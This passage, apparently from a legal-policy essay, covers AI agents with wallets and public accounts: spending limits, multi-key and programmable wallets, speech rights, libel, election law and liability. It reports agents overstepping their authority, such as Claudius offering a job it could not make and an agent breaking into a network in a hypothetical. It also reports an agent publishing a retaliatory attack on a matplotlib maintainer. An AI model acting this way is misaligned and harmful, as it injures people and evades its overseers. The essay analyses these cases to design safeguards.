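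The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) gives the higher value and a more specific cause. According to the article, a crash had erased the agent's record of its balance, so the agent mistook its whole holding for a recent purchase. The source is weak, and this explanation may be wrong. On either valuation, though, the intended gift was worth only a few hundred dollars, and a wallet with a $500 payment limit would have blocked the transfer.

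### What a spending policy has to settle

A policy should first state what the money is for. A broad goal such as "reduce expenses", another of Mondaq's examples, lets the agent choose the method. A specific goal such as "pay for the archive's servers and commission illustrations for it" makes surprises much less likely. The policy should also list commitments the agent may not make, such as loans, trades and job offers. During Project Vend, Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the fridge, although it had no authority to hire and the wage was below California's minimum.

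The policy must also specify whom the agent may pay. Claudius and Luna both referred to payment accounts that didn't exist, and Truth Terminal reportedly made up a bitcoin address. A list of approved payees stops money going to an invented address if a human confirms each new entry with the payee, but it also prevents the agent from hiring a new illustrator by itself. A board could accept some risk and let the agent pay new payees up to $100.

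The policy should limit each payment, total spending per day and the wallet's balance. It should count what the agent promises as well as what it pays, because a contract for $400 a month can cost $4,800 over a year. If the host were a Delaware AIC, the limits would also have to keep the company above its minimum capital.

Human approval helps only if the human knows something the agent doesn't, or notices something it missed. The employee who stopped the onion contract happened to know the law. An approver should therefore see the payee, the purpose, the remaining budget and recent payments to the same payee, and should get few enough requests to read each one properly.

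The most important rule is the one that sets who may change the others. Anyone who can raise a limit from $500 to $500,000 in practice controls everything in the wallet. Staff once held a vote that was only supposed to choose a name for the business's AI chief executive, but Claudius announced that an Anthropic employee had been elected to the post. The people running the trial had to restore the AI executive, Seymour Cash.

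The AI agent shouldn't be able to change its spending rules or decide who can. A sensible policy lets any one director lower a limit immediately but requires at least two directors and a few days' delay to raise it.

### How to make the limits hold

The board of a foundation or company can adopt a spending policy by resolution. Directors and staff then have a duty to follow it, and a court or supervisor can judge them by it. But a resolution can't stop software from sending a payment. A supplier that had no reason to know about a spending limit may also be able to enforce a contract that exceeds it.

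A bank mandate is the customer's instruction to its bank about who can authorise payments and up to what amount. If the mandate requires two people for transfers above $10,000, the bank should refuse a larger transfer that only one has approved. But the bank doesn't check whether the payment suits the foundation's purpose. An AI agent that uses a director's login also appears to the bank to be the director. For business transfers in the United States, the customer usually bears the loss if the payment passed a commercially reasonable security check. Card payments are somewhat safer because the cardholder can dispute some of them.

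A basic blockchain account offers less protection than a bank. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Web 4.0* that one private key controls a standard Ethereum account, and the owner can't add rules about what the key may sign. An AI agent that has the key can therefore spend the entire balance.

A multi-key wallet, like the one Truth Terminal's council uses, doesn't rely on a single key. If it requires two keys out of three, one thief or careless director can't empty it, and the group can still pay if someone loses a key. If the group loses two keys, it can't move the money. The wallet also doesn't ensure that the signers understand what they are signing. In February 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion from a multi-key wallet after its signers approved a transaction that their screens had displayed incorrectly.

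Programmable wallets can enforce more detailed rules because the account is itself a program. It can cap daily spending or give an AI agent a temporary key. Xia and colleagues report that the technology is immature, since only two of the 13 Ethereum standards that deal directly with AI agents are final. They also cite a security analysis that found new attack routes where two of the main wallet standards interact.

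A dollar limit creates another problem if the wallet holds memecoins, because the program needs a price for them. A wrong price could let a large transfer pass as a small one. Xia and colleagues mention a $1.78 million loss at Moonwell, a lending service, from a misconfigured price feed. A board can avoid this by giving the agent only dollars or stablecoins, or by setting the limit in tokens.

Google announced a different approach, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. The user signs a "mandate", a digital record of what an agent may buy. A user who is present signs the exact basket and price, while one who will be absent signs conditions in advance, such as two concert tickets for at most $200. The agent then completes the purchase when it finds a match. The merchant and the payment company can check the signature, which also provides evidence if somebody disputes the purchase.

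A mandate can prove that the user authorised a kind of purchase, but not that the purchase was wise. Ten mandates for $200 each permit $2,000 of spending unless something else limits the total. The protocol doesn't control payments made outside it, so an agent that also has a private key can ignore its mandates.

Each of these methods leaves a gap that another can partly close. A foundation could keep most of its money in a bank or a multi-key wallet and transfer a small allowance to a programmable wallet for the agent. The board's resolution would then cover what the software can't check, such as whether a $260 contract is legal.

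### A three-tier policy in practice

Suppose a foundation's board adopts these rules for its AI agent's wallet:

- The agent can make payments of up to $500 automatically, with a cap of $2,000 a day.
- Payments above $500 and up to $10,000 wait 24 hours, during which any director can veto them.
- Larger payments need signatures from two of three humans who each have a key.

A fault now makes the agent try to pay the same $500 bill twenty times. The wallet makes four payments and blocks the rest for the day. If nobody notices the fault for three days, the automatic payments total at most $6,000, provided the wallet adds up spending over any 24-hour period. If the count resets at midnight instead, 72 hours can include parts of four dates, and the loss could reach $8,000.

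The delayed payments are more dangerous because the rules don't limit how many the agent can request. It could request ten payments of $10,000 in the first hour, and if no director looked at them, $100,000 would leave the wallet a day later. With a cap of $10,000 a day on these requests, only two such payments could go out before the three days were over, and a director could still veto the third.

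| Rules in force during a three-day fault | Automatic payments | Delayed payments | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three rules above | $6,000 | No limit | The whole wallet |
| The same rules plus a $10,000 daily cap on delayed payments | $6,000 | $20,000 | $26,000 |
| The same rules and cap, but the wallet holds only $5,000 | Up to $5,000 | Up to $5,000 | $5,000 |

The last row applies to the foundation described earlier, which gives its AI agent a $5,000 monthly allowance. A small balance is the simplest protection because it works even when no director is watching.

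An agent can also get around the tiers by splitting a bill. If it owes an illustrator $2,000, it could make four payments of $500 on the same day and avoid the veto period. It might do this without meaning to deceive anyone, for example because somebody told it to settle the bill that day. To prevent this, the wallet should treat all payments to one payee within a week as a single payment.

A request made on Saturday morning will go through on Sunday morning unless a director reads the alert and vetoes it over the weekend, so the board might count only working days toward the veto period. In Delaware, directors can't approve a plan by staying silent. The board should therefore word the rule as authority it has already delegated to the agent, subject to a director's veto, which would probably avoid the problem.

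### When the AI pays for itself, its creator or an unpopular cause

Conflict-of-interest law mainly covers people who owe duties to the organisation, such as directors and trustees. An AI system owes no such duties, so a payment that benefits the system or its maker may not trigger any legal check until a human gets involved. The spending policy therefore has to include its own check on such payments.

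Spending on computing power is the most likely source of conflict. Luna's AI model cost about as much as the shop took in, so an agent that could choose its own model and usage would control one of its host's largest expenses. An agent instructed to improve its work could overspend without any desire for power, because it may find that a more expensive model does the work better. Anthropic also warns that more capable systems may have reason to acquire resources without human oversight.

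The board could let the agent renew its existing hosting service automatically but require human approval for any increase. A director could ask for a one-month trial and compare the results with the extra cost. The contract with the hosting company should be in the host organisation's name, and a human should control the administrator's account. Otherwise the agent could rent more machines and run copies of itself without the board's knowledge.

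Many computing services bill after use, which makes the wallet's limits less effective. An agent could run up a $30,000 bill in a weekend, and the host would owe the money even if the wallet blocked the payment. The board therefore also needs a usage limit at the provider.

Payments to the creator are harder to judge because the creator often shapes what the AI system proposes. For example, Truth Terminal's repeated offer to give Ayrey its money came from a model he had trained on his own writing. Such an offer is poor evidence that the payment is a good idea, even if the creator did nothing to encourage it.

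People without a stake in the decision should make it. If the creator holds one of three keys, the creator should abstain and the other two key holders should both sign. Those two should compare the price with what a stranger would charge for the same work and write down their reasons. If the host is a US private foundation, it must also avoid the tax on self-dealing.

A creator can benefit indirectly from a purchase. For example, Ayrey owned GOAT tokens in 2024, and the project later bought more GOAT. If he still had his tokens, the purchase would have tended to support their price. No report suggests that this was the reason for the purchase, but a policy should still require the creator and the directors to disclose which tokens they own and to stay out of decisions about buying or selling them.

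The AI system may also propose a gift to a cause that the directors dislike. If the gift is outside the foundation's purpose, they have to refuse it. If it fits the purpose, whether they can refuse depends on the charter. Under an ordinary charter, they can refuse if they think the money would do more good elsewhere, because making that judgment is part of their job.

A founder who wants to give the AI system more influence could limit the board's veto to gifts that are unlawful, outside the purpose or unaffordable. Directors might then have to allow a payment they consider harmful, which conflicts with their duty to use their own judgment, and a court might not enforce the limit. A less risky option is a small fund, where the board approves a list of 200 charities and lets the AI system give away $5,000 a year among them. The directors would probably dislike some of the choices, but they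 would have accepted that in advance. The fund should not pay for political messages, because that raises questions about speech as well as money.

### What the human account holder has to do

Since April 2026, the financial technology company Meow has let an AI agent form a company, get a tax number, open a business account and send payments from one typed instruction, according to the Miami Herald. Meow's own announcement, *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account* (Crawford, 2026), adds that the agent can issue corporate cards. Before giving an agent access, a board should check whether it can also set the limits on those cards, because that would let it change part of the spending policy.

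Under US rules, a bank that opens an account for a company generally has to identify every individual who owns at least 25% of it and one individual with significant responsibility for running it, such as the chief executive. A non-profit corporation has no owners, so it only has to name the individual who runs it. An AI system can't fill that role because the rules require an individual. The Treasury's 2025 exemption ended domestic companies' ownership reports to the government, but banks must still make these checks.

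The individual named to the bank should be able to explain what the account is for, where its money comes from and why the agent made a particular payment. A bank's monitoring software may flag an account that sends dozens of identical payments at night, and the bank can freeze the account until somebody explains them satisfactorily. A founder who lends their name but never looks at the account won't be able to explain them. Knowingly giving a bank false information about who controls a company can also be a federal crime.

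Anyone can create a cryptocurrency wallet without an identity check, but a regulated exchange, like a bank, must identify its customers before they can sell coins for dollars. US exchanges must also pass on the sender's details with transfers of $3,000 or more to another financial institution. For an AI agent's wallet, the customer and the sender would be the host organisation or its operator.

Sanctions apply to the agent's payments even if no human chose the payee. The US Treasury can fine a host organisation for paying a sanctioned person without proving that anyone there knew about the sanctions. This is another reason to have a list of approved payees, which the host should keep checking against sanctions lists because governments add names throughout the year.

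The rules become much stricter if the AI agent moves money for other people. A host generally isn't a money transmitter if its bot spends the host's own coins on servers, but it might be if the bot accepts coins from followers and forwards them to others. Money transmitters must register with the Treasury, run an anti-money-laundering programme and report suspicious transactions, and most states also require a licence. Operating without a required state licence is a federal crime, even if the operator didn't know the state required one.

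## Who decides what the AI system may publish, and whose speech is it?

The owner of an account decides what an AI system publishes there, within the platform's rules. If a board deletes its bot's drafts, or X suspends the account, neither violates anyone's constitutional rights, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts only the government. Free-speech law matters when a legislature bans certain posts or a court orders somebody to pay damages for them. A judge then has to ask whether the rights at stake are those of the AI system, the organisation that publishes through it, or the readers.

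Under current US law, the AI system has no free-speech rights, and the safest basis for protecting its posts is readers' right to receive information. If no human chose the words, it is unsettled whether the organisation has free-speech rights in them.

### The AI system's own rights

Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, compares AI systems to a Belgian in Brussels, who can seek the truth and enrich American culture. But the Constitution generally protects only US citizens and people on US territory, and non-humans have no constitutional rights anywhere. In *Miles v. City Council of Augusta* (1983), a federal appeals court held that Blackie, a talking cat whose owners charged people to hear him, was not a "person" under the Bill of Rights. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* recounts that the court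 saw no need for the owners to assert Blackie's rights because he could "clearly speak for himself".

The law professors Toni Massaro and Helen Norton argued in 2016 that existing doctrine poses few barriers to speech rights for advanced AI speakers. Salib replies that they show why such speech might be valuable, as speech by Belgians might also be, but not that any court would recognise the speaker. He adds that a court that did recognise an AI speaker would face strange questions, such as whether one copy of a model could bring a free-speech case that an identical copy had already lost.

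### Does the organisation speak if no human chose the words?

In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on corporations spending their own money on advertisements for or against candidates. The Court reasoned that a corporation is an association of citizens, who don't lose their right to speak by incorporating. On Salib's reading, a corporation can claim free-speech rights only when a person connected with it could claim them too. He cites a 2020 decision in which the Court held that the foreign affiliates of American charities had no First Amendment rights, because the people behind them were foreigners abroad.

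Suppose a Delaware foundation runs a bot that posts without review, and the state bans some of its posts. Salib would say the foundation has no speech of its own to defend. Nobody at the foundation wrote the words, and neither did the model's developers, who can't predict what it will write and would disagree with much of it. But Salib accepts that a writer who puts an AI's text into her own paper adopts it as her speech, and a director who picks a draft and publishes it seems to do the same.

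In the best-known essay on the subject, Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson agree that AI programs have no rights themselves, but think their output may be protected through the rights of the programs' creators and, more importantly, their users (the introduction appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*). The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, argues in *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem* that developers make expressive choices when they select training data, write a system prompt or set filters. In a discussion published by FIRE, one speaker went further, arguing that freedom of the press has always covered the use of a machine, so a company keeps its rights even if it lets the machine generate output without interfering.

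In *Hurley* (1995), the Supreme Court protected the organisers of a Boston parade although they had admitted nearly every group that applied, because a speaker doesn't have to edit the contributions into one exact message. But in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a concurring opinion whether a human has made any expressive choice when a platform tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the tool decides which posts are hateful.

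Whether an AI system's posts count as a foundation's speech should probably depend on what the humans told the system to do. A foundation that tells it to argue for protecting wetlands has chosen the message, even if no one there reads the posts, much as politicians can give speeches that others wrote. The foundation has chosen very little if it lets the system post about anything. So the more freedom a founder gives the system, the weaker the foundation's claim to be the speaker may be.

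### Readers' rights and the *Garcia* case

The foundation could still defend its readers' right to receive the posts. The Supreme Court recognised such a right in 1965, when it struck down a law under which the post office delivered communist propaganda from abroad only to Americans who asked for it. The right has limits. In 1972, the Court let the government refuse a visa to the Belgian Marxist Ernest Mandel even though American professors wanted to hear him speak.

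The main AI case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused, writing that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", as Courthouse News reported. She was not prepared "at this stage" to hold that they are speech, according to the Free Speech Center, but she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive them.

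The order was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, who left open whether AI output is speech, though commentators sometimes cite it as a ruling that it is not. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* points out that a company has no automatic right to appeal such an order immediately. The parties then agreed to settle. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case in January 2026 and gave them 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case. Other courts will have to answer the question. *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* (Capriel, 2026) describes a federal case in which the parties were still arguing about it on 14 October.

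The choice between speakers' and readers' rights affects how hard it is to defend a law. A government normally needs a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule to restrict protected speech because of its content. Salib wants courts to apply less demanding tests to laws restricting AI output. He thinks some narrow safety laws might pass the strict tests, but the laws most likely to prevent a catastrophe would struggle to do so. His opponents worry about political censorship. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warns in *Chatbot Output Can Reflect Human Expression* (2025) that without any protection the government could ban chatbots that criticise it.

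These positions overlap, since Salib also accepts that readers have a protected interest. A law against bots criticising the governor would probably fail on either view, but a law requiring a safety filter could pass under his test and fail under the stricter one. California's SB 1119, which FIRE considers unconstitutional, may provide a test case. It limits what companion chatbots may tell minors and forbids the chatbots to claim to be human. Its main duties start on 1 July 2027. The law might not cover a bot that posts to the general public, because such a bot may not count as a companion chatbot.

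### What European law asks instead

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to receive and impart information, and the European Court of Human Rights applies it to companies. It lets governments restrict expression where necessary in a democratic society, for example to protect someone's reputation. A European judge can therefore focus more on whether a restriction is proportionate than on whether software speaks. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* (2026) introduces an article by the law professor Evelyn Aswad that examines generative AI under the similar right in international law.

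The European Union also tells publishers when to disclose their use of AI. Article 50 of its AI Act contains three duties that matter for a bot with a public account:

- A provider must design an AI system that talks directly to people so that they know it is an AI, unless that is obvious.
- A provider of a system that generates text, images or sound must put a machine-readable mark on the output.
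- An organisation that uses AI to write text informing the public on matters of public interest must disclose this. It doesn't have to if a human has reviewed the text and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it.

The act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. Amendments adopted in 2026 appear to extend the deadline for adding the machine-readable mark to 2 December 2026 for generators that were already on the market. The act can also apply to an American foundation if people in the EU use its system's output.

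The United States has no general equivalent. Since 2019, California has banned undisclosed bots, but only when someone uses one to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A bot that posts poems under a human name would probably be legal there.

Under the European exception, text that a human has reviewed doesn't need a label. But a host that relies on the exception has to name the person or company responsible for the text, which makes them an obvious defendant if it is libellous.

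### Whose state of mind counts in a libel case?

Constitutional protection doesn't make a bot's owner immune from defamation claims. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, expects courts to protect most AI output but keep the existing exceptions, including the one for defamation. In the United States, a public figure suing over a false statement has to prove "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted its truth. A private person usually has to prove at least negligence.

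These tests are hard to apply to software. *AI and Defamation*, a reading list by Grimmelmann, includes work by Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that AI programs lack the intentions that some kinds of liability require. If they are right, a court has to consider a human's state of mind instead. The Supreme Court did this for a newspaper in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the case that created the actual-malice test. The newspaper's files contained articles that contradicted a political advertisement it had printed, but the Court considered what the people responsible for publishing the advertisement knew.

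This rule favours a host whose staff read nothing. If the bot libels a senator and nobody at the host knew about the post, the senator would struggle to prove actual malice, even if the model's training data contained the truth. Delaware's draft bill would change this for its AI-managed companies by presuming that the company knows whatever its AI agent "can derive". The host's position also worsens once somebody complains, because a human then knows about the problem and can be at fault for leaving the post up. A private person could argue that running the bot without any checks was negligent.

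The leading American case is *Walters v. OpenAI*. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. OpenAI argued that it had not published anything, because ChatGPT was only "a private drafting tool", according to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*. A Georgia court refused to dismiss the case in January 2024, but ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The court found that the journalist had seen the warnings about errors and soon learned the claim was false. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent or acted with actual malice, and that he had suffered no damage.

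A bot on X would lose much of this defence. Its posts go to the public, and a reader who sees one in a feed may not have seen the warning in the bot's profile. Many readers will also have no document to check the post against.

Newer claimants have looked for better evidence of fault. The activist Robby Starbuck has sued Google over false statements by its AI tools. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) describes Starbuck's unusual theory of actual malice, which seems to rely on the chatbot's own output as evidence against Google. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot that invents crimes could also invent an account of what Google knew. Proof that Google's staff had read his complaints would be much stronger.

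English defamation law depends less on the publisher's state of mind than US law does. A claimant generally has to show serious harm to their reputation but doesn't have to prove fault, and the publisher then has to establish a defence, such as truth. One defence requires a reasonable belief that publication was in the public interest. A host whose staff never read the post would have trouble claiming that anyone held that belief. Not having read the post may therefore weaken the host's position in England, even though it helps against a public figure's claim in the United States.

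### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent wrote an attack on a private individual, Scott Shambaugh, after he rejected its code. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The agent had submitted a small speed improvement from an account called crabby-rathbun, also known as MJ Rathbun. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agent responded to the rejection with a link to a blog post about him. The post accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and of rejecting the code because an AI had written it, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

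The project required a human to be involved in new code. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the maintainers had also reserved this task for beginners who wanted to learn. They later decided the improvement wasn't worth having anyway.

It was unclear at first whether a human had ordered the attack. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that keeps an agent's personality in a "soul" document that both the agent and its owner can edit. Shambaugh thought the agent could have treated the rejection as an attack on its identity, but he didn't rule out a human instruction. The operator later came forward anonymously and said the agent had run with minimal supervision, according to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Outsiders can't easily check this claim, and 404 Media noted that humans had posed as agents on Moltbook, a social network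 for AI agents.

Shambaugh thinks it makes little difference who started it, since one person with a hundred such agents could harass thousands of people. He is right about the danger, but the difference would matter in court, because an operator who ordered the post knew what they were publishing, while one who never saw it was at most careless. In either case, Shambaugh would have difficulty suing over this post. US law protects opinions, and "gatekeeping" is mostly an opinion, so he would need to find a false statement of fact.

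Even so, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link directly to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story, but had to withdraw its article because an AI tool had made up quotations attributed to him.

### Four ways to edit an AI system

The simplest safeguard in the matplotlib case would have been to require human approval of any post about a named private person. More generally, a host can choose among four editorial arrangements.

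| Arrangement | Delay | Censorship | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human selects among drafts | Hours, or until the human wakes up | High, and readers can't see it | The human becomes the author in practice |
| A human can veto but not edit | As long as one careful reading | Low if vetoes are rare | The human approves a libel |
| A filter checks each post | Seconds | Depends on the settings | The filter can't tell whether a claim is true |
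| A human corrects posts afterwards | None | Low | The damage is done before anyone acts |

Truth Terminal uses the first arrangement, with Andy Ayrey choosing among the bot's drafts. This gives the posts the best claim to constitutional protection, since a human has adopted each one, but readers can't tell how much of the bot's personality comes from Ayrey's choices. Ayrey told Agnew he wasn't sure whether "the agent" was the model, the ideas in it or the bot.

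Anthropic chose the second arrangement for Claude Opus 3, a model it retired on 5 January 2026. In an interview before then, the model expressed interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works", and staff suggested a blog. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* sets out the terms. The model would write weekly essays for at least three months. Staff would review each essay and post it by hand without editing it, and would have "a high bar" for vetoing it.

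These terms protect the wording better than Ayrey's method, but staff still influence the content by choosing the prompts and deciding whether the model sees its earlier essays or the news. Anthropic doesn't define the high bar, and it could change the terms because the model has no contract to enforce. Anthropic also states that Opus 3 doesn't speak for the company. *Claude's Corner*, Reletter's directory entry for the newsletter, shows this disclaimer on one post. The disclaimer makes clear whose views the posts express, but it wouldn't defeat a libel claim, because anyone who knowingly publishes another's libel can be liable for it.

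Manual review works if an AI system writes one essay a week. If it drafts 200 posts a day, a reviewer who spends one minute on each would need three hours and 20 minutes every day, and would probably start skimming.

A filter avoids this delay, but it misses some libels and blocks some harmless posts. Suppose a bot writes 1,000 posts a month, of which five are libellous, and a filter catches 80% of the libels but also blocks 4% of the harmless posts. It would block four libels and about 40 harmless posts. The host could have a human read those 44 posts and release the harmless ones, which is much less work than reading all 1,000, but the fifth libel would be published without human review.

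Correcting a statement after publication works for trivial errors. The host can delete a wrong opening time within minutes. In many US states, a prompt retraction also reduces the damages for libel. But a correction rarely reaches everyone who saw the original, and other AI systems may already have copied the error.

A host could combine these methods. A filter would let ordinary posts through at once and hold any post about an identifiable person, an election, health or an asset in the wallet. An editor could approve or veto the held posts but not rewrite them, and would publish a monthly count of vetoes with the reason for each. As with the spending rules, the AI agent should not be able to edit the filter or its own standing instructions, and its creator should not decide on posts that mention the creator.

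### Posts that raise the price of the bot's own coins

A system that controls both money and speech can get around limits that would work if it controlled only one. Posting costs nothing, so a payment limit doesn't restrict it, but a post can change the value of what the wallet holds. When Truth Terminal's GOAT tokens were worth about $635,000, a post that raised their price by 10% would have added about $63,500 on paper without any payment. Ayrey told Agnew that many people were making a lot of money from a bot that "reasons like a toddler".

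Praising a coin you own can be legal, but it becomes legally risky if you hide the holding or plan to sell when the price rises. In 2021 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator for commodity markets, sued the software entrepreneur John McAfee for allegedly buying coins in secret, promoting them on Twitter and selling them. He died before trial. Securities and Exchange Commission staff said in February 2025 that typical memecoins are not securities, so the rules for shares may not apply, but general fraud law and the commodity rules still can.

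These rules mostly require intent or recklessness, so a court would again look at the humans. An editor would risk liability by approving a post that praises a coin, knowing that the wallet holds a lot of it, and then selling the next day. If one agent wrote the post and another made the sale, with no human involved, a regulator would have to argue that connecting the wallet to the account without a barrier was reckless.

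The host can build that barrier by publishing the wallet's main holdings and blocking sales of any coin for 30 days after the bot mentions it. It could also ban posts about coins in the wallet, but then a stranger could stop the bot from discussing a coin by sending one to the wallet. The ban should therefore cover only coins the host has bought or formally accepted.

### Paying to spread its own views

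An agent with a wallet can also pay platforms to show its posts to more people, or pay humans to repeat them. Under the example policy in the previous section, it could spend up to $2,000 a day in payments of $500 or less, or $60,000 in a 30-day month. A rule that adds up payments to each payee would stop it from buying that much advertising from a single platform, but not from paying 20 different influencers $100 each in a day.

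The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, expects people who endorse a product for money to disclose the payment clearly. The same principle applies when the bot is the endorser, so if a coin's creator sends it tokens in return for a mention, the host should disclose them. The commission's rules don't generally cover a paid essay about philosophy or the rights of AI systems, because nobody is selling anything. Without disclosure, readers could mistake 20 paid posts for 20 independent opinions. A host should set a separate promotion budget, require a label on every paid post and have a human approve each campaign.

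### Elections

*Citizens United* lets an American company spend its own money on advertisements about candidates, as long as it doesn't coordinate them with a campaign, but the company can't give corporate money to a federal candidate. An AI agent could break the rule against coordination by emailing a campaign to ask which advertisement would help most, so its tools should not let it contact campaigns.

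A charity has much less freedom. Section 501(c)(3) bars charities from taking part in any campaign for or against a candidate, and the ban expressly includes publishing statements. One unreviewed post urging people to vote for somebody could breach it, even if the post cost nothing. The charity risks its tax exemption and a 10% tax on any money it spent. A charity can still discuss political issues, although a private foundation also has to avoid most lobbying. In July 2025 the IRS said in a court filing that the ban doesn't cover a church speaking to its own congregation about candidates in the light of its faith, but that interpretation wouldn't protect a foundation whose bot posts on X.

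Federal law bans foreign nationals from spending money on American elections or taking part in an organisation's decisions to do so. The ban covers Swiss and Cayman foundations. An American company can also break the law if a foreigner without permanent residence decides which of its bot's political advertisements to run. Replacing that person with software might not solve the problem, because a prosecutor could ask who wrote the software's instructions.

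Existing rules limit who may spend and require disclosure, but they don't limit how much an independent speaker may say. The Supreme Court has held that the government may not restrict some speakers in order to even out how much each one says. Salib asks whether that principle can hold when an AI system can copy itself at almost no cost and run personalised campaigns that crowd out humans. A legislature that tried to cap the number of bots would face a constitutional challenge, but a host organisation can limit its AI system to one account, and forbid it to post or pay for anything about a candidate, without facing one.

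## Who answers for the harm, and who can stop the system?

Suppose a small organisation with $500,000 in assets runs an AI agent that maintains a public archive. The board tells the agent to reduce its computing costs. The agent breaks into a cold-storage company's poorly protected network to run its jobs there, and crashes the cooling controls. Medicines worth $10 million spoil. Nobody at the organisation ordered the break-in, and the storage company had never heard of the archive.

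The storage company would sue the organisation first. Without a contract to rely on, the company would probably have to prove negligence, meaning that the organisation failed to take reasonable care. American courts sometimes use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which it is negligent to skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. If a $20,000 network filter would have removed a 1% chance of a $10 million loss, the organisation was negligent under this formula, because the expected loss was $100,000.

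A jury might disagree. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that jurors care much more about how common a precaution is than about its cost. If few small organisations buy such filters, jurors may forgive this one for not buying them.

The organisation could also argue that nobody could have foreseen the break-in. Blycha and colleagues answer that published incidents have already put deployers on notice that agents exceed their instructions. The legal test is whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. Their argument seems strong against anyone who gives an agent unrestricted internet access.

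Even if the storage company wins, it can collect at most $500,000, less whatever the organisation has spent on its defence. It needs another defendant for the remaining $9.5 million.

### The board, the member and limited liability

If the organisation is a foundation, its directors don't owe its debts. The storage company could sue a director who was personally careless, such as one who ignored a warning about the agent's network access. But the federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 generally protects unpaid directors of US non-profits from claims of ordinary negligence. A director who supervised the agent badly has usually breached a duty to the foundation, not to the storage company. If the foundation goes bankrupt, the bankruptcy trustee could sue the director for that breach and share the proceeds among the creditors.

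If the organisation is a company, its owners have limited liability, but courts can pierce the corporate veil and make them pay. According to Arbel and colleagues, courts may do this when the company has too little capital, when its owners mix its money with their own, or when the company is a cover for fraud.

Courts often won't hold an owner personally liable just because the company had too little capital. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi injured a pedestrian. Its owner, William Carlton, had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000 per cab. New York's highest court refused to make Carlton pay merely because the company had so little, since it carried the insurance the law required. The archive's owner could make the same argument, because no law requires an ordinary LLC to hold more than $500,000.

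Under the Delaware General Assembly's draft, an AIC's failure to observe corporate formalities wouldn't by itself be a reason to hold its owner liable, which would further weaken one traditional argument for piercing the corporate veil.

Creditors have a better chance of recovering money if the owner has moved it out of the company. If the owner took out $2 million when the company was already in trouble, creditors can often recover the payment under the law on voidable transfers without piercing the corporate veil. A new company that takes over the business may also inherit the old company's debts.

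None of this helps if there is no owner to pursue, as with a foundation or a memberless LLC of the kind Bayern describes.

### The founder, the developer and the hosting provider

The founder is liable for their own negligence whichever form the organisation takes. A founder who connected the agent to the internet without network limits, then retired, could still be sued. If the founder has died, the storage company would have to claim against the estate, often within months. A founder who set the system up carefully ten years ago may not be liable.

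The model's developer is probably the only defendant that could pay $10 million. To win, a plaintiff would have to prove that the model was defective or that the developer was careless, and the developer will reply that the organisation chose the tools and the instructions. The judge in the *Garcia* case allowed product-liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed, but the parties settled before trial.

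Blycha and colleagues report a larger case, in which California sued the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November 2026, alleging that OpenAI had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The allegations are unproven and concern agents that OpenAI itself was running, but a ruling on what counts as adequate safeguards could still help people harmed by a customer's agent.

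Europe's new product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It wouldn't help the storage company, because only individuals can claim under it and it excludes property used only for business.

The hosting provider is the least promising defendant until someone warns it about the attack. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for a terrorist attack merely because terrorists had used their ordinary services. A provider that receives proof of an attack and keeps the server running is much more exposed to liability. The storage company should therefore email its evidence to the provider before it calls a lawyer.

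### Why the organisation skips the precaution

The same figures explain why the organisation probably didn't buy the filter. The expected harm is 1% of $10 million, or $100,000. But the organisation can't lose more than the $500,000 it has, so its own expected loss is 1% of that, or $5,000. Spending $20,000 to avoid an expected loss of $5,000 makes no financial sense for the organisation, even though it would save everyone together $80,000.

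Steven Shavell, who studies the economics of law, called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. The organisation gains financially from the precaution only if 1% of its assets exceeds $20,000, so it needs more than $2 million at stake:

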